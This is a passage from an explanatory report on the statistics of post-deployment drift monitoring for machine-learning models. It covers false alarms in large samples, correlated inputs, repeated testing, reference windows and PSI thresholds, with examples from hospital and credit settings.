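Hospitals often monitor much less systematically. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes them relying on informal user feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

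The paper argues that monitoring should use hypothesis tests with explicit limits on false alarms and missed changes. The hospital would first test for a change in the data. If that test raised an alarm, the hospital would collect labels and test whether performance had fallen by more than a tolerance chosen on clinical grounds. This would make decisions reproducible and easier for regulators to check, and it would limit the cost of labelling. However, the hospital would miss any loss of performance that the first test cannot detect, so it should also label some cases at regular intervals.

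The proposal also assumes that inputs within each period are independent and identically distributed, which is often untrue in live use.

### Large samples and ordinary variation

Some of the tiny differences that become significant in large samples are part of normal operation. Suppose the bank's weekly average income normally varies around its long-run value with a standard deviation 0.02 times that of individual incomes. A test at the 5% level that treats all applicants as independent ignores this variation, so it raises an alarm in 5.5% of ordinary weeks with 100 applicants a week, 17% with 2,500 and 92% with a million.

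Having more applicants each week cannot solve this problem. The team has to either measure the variation between past weeks and include it in the standard error, or test whether the shift exceeds a tolerance.

### Related inputs

Inputs from the same patient, customer or day tend to resemble each other. The X-ray dataset has about three images per patient. With many features, even a weak resemblance can invalidate a test of means.

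In a variation of the earlier example with 1,000 independent features, the 200 inputs in each sample are two visits from each of 100 patients, and each feature has a correlation of 0.2 between a patient's two visits. A test of one feature then has a false alarm rate of about 7% instead of 5%. But Chen and Qin's statistic averages 2 when nothing has changed, above its cut-off of 0.74, so their test raises a false alarm about 99% of the time. This happens because the correlation accumulates over 1,000 features, so each product of two visits by the same patient averages 200.

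An ordinary permutation test does not help, because the inputs are not exchangeable. The analyst can instead keep each patient's inputs together when shuffling, and leave out products between inputs from the same patient. If inputs from the same week are related, the analyst has to keep each week's inputs together.

### Repeated tests

A daily test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing. Subasri and colleagues tested daily with a p-value threshold of 0.01, which they chose because it gave the best results when alarms triggered retraining. That threshold still gives about three or four false alarms a year. They used 14-day windows, so consecutive tests shared 13 days of data and false alarms would tend to come in runs.

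A Bonferroni correction for a year of daily tests requires a p-value of about 0.00014, and a permutation test needs at least 7,299 shuffles to produce one that small. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* recommends methods designed for continuous use, some of which rely on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. If the team multiplies the e-values from successive independent batches and nothing has changed, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can check the product as often as they like.

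### Seasons and the reference window

If the reference sample comes from one season, a fixed reference makes every other season look like a shift. A reference that moves forward with the live data reduces this problem but can make a slow change hard to detect. Suppose a feature's mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations a week. The windows in the X-ray study start 60 days apart, so the feature's means in consecutive windows always differ by about 0.09 standard deviations. With 500 inputs in each window, a test of this feature detects that difference only about a quarter of the time. After a year, the difference from a fixed reference would be 0.52 standard deviations, more than eight standard errors.

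A moving reference also stops showing a permanent change once the reference window includes it, and can raise a second alarm when a temporary change ends. A team can use a fixed reference to track total change and a recent one to find when sudden changes happened. Comparing each month with the same month of the previous year removes a regular seasonal pattern, but needs at least a year of data and fails if the previous year was unusual.

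### Setting the alarm threshold

Many companies use fixed thresholds for the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of inputs in r categories. If these are pⱼ in training and qⱼ in use, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) from 0.10 to 0.25 indicates a moderate change, and a higher value indicates a significant one. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these thresholds have no statistical basis, because the error rates depend on the sample sizes, n₁ and n₂, and the number of categories, r. When the distribution has not changed, PSI × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom.

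With ten categories and 100 inputs in each sample, the population stability index (PSI) averages 0.18 when the distribution has not changed, and it exceeds 0.10 about 83% of the time. With a million inputs in each sample, PSI exceeds 0.00003 only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A fixed threshold can still set how much change to tolerate when samples are large, but not when they are small. Ba also describes how to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms when monitoring many features. The theory assumes that inputs are independent.

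A threshold based on past quiet periods accounts for ordinary variation without a formula, but it needs many such periods. If the current period is no different from 29 earlier ones, it still has a 1 in 30 chance of giving the largest distance. A false alarm rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 earlier periods of the same length and sample size.

The Trendyol researchers set their threshold for the random-feature test from the 99th percentile of just 29 blocks. One unusual block largely determined this threshold, which was about 50 times the average of the other 28 blocks. A threshold based on the mean and standard deviation, like the one Kanneganti and colleagues used, has the same weakness, since an outlier raises both.

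Removing the outlier would make the monitor more sensitive, but similar blocks would then trigger alarms, so the choice depends on whether the team wants to be alerted to them. The team should also check the model's accuracy in the quiet periods once their labels arrive, because the threshold may otherwise be based on periods when the model already had a problem.
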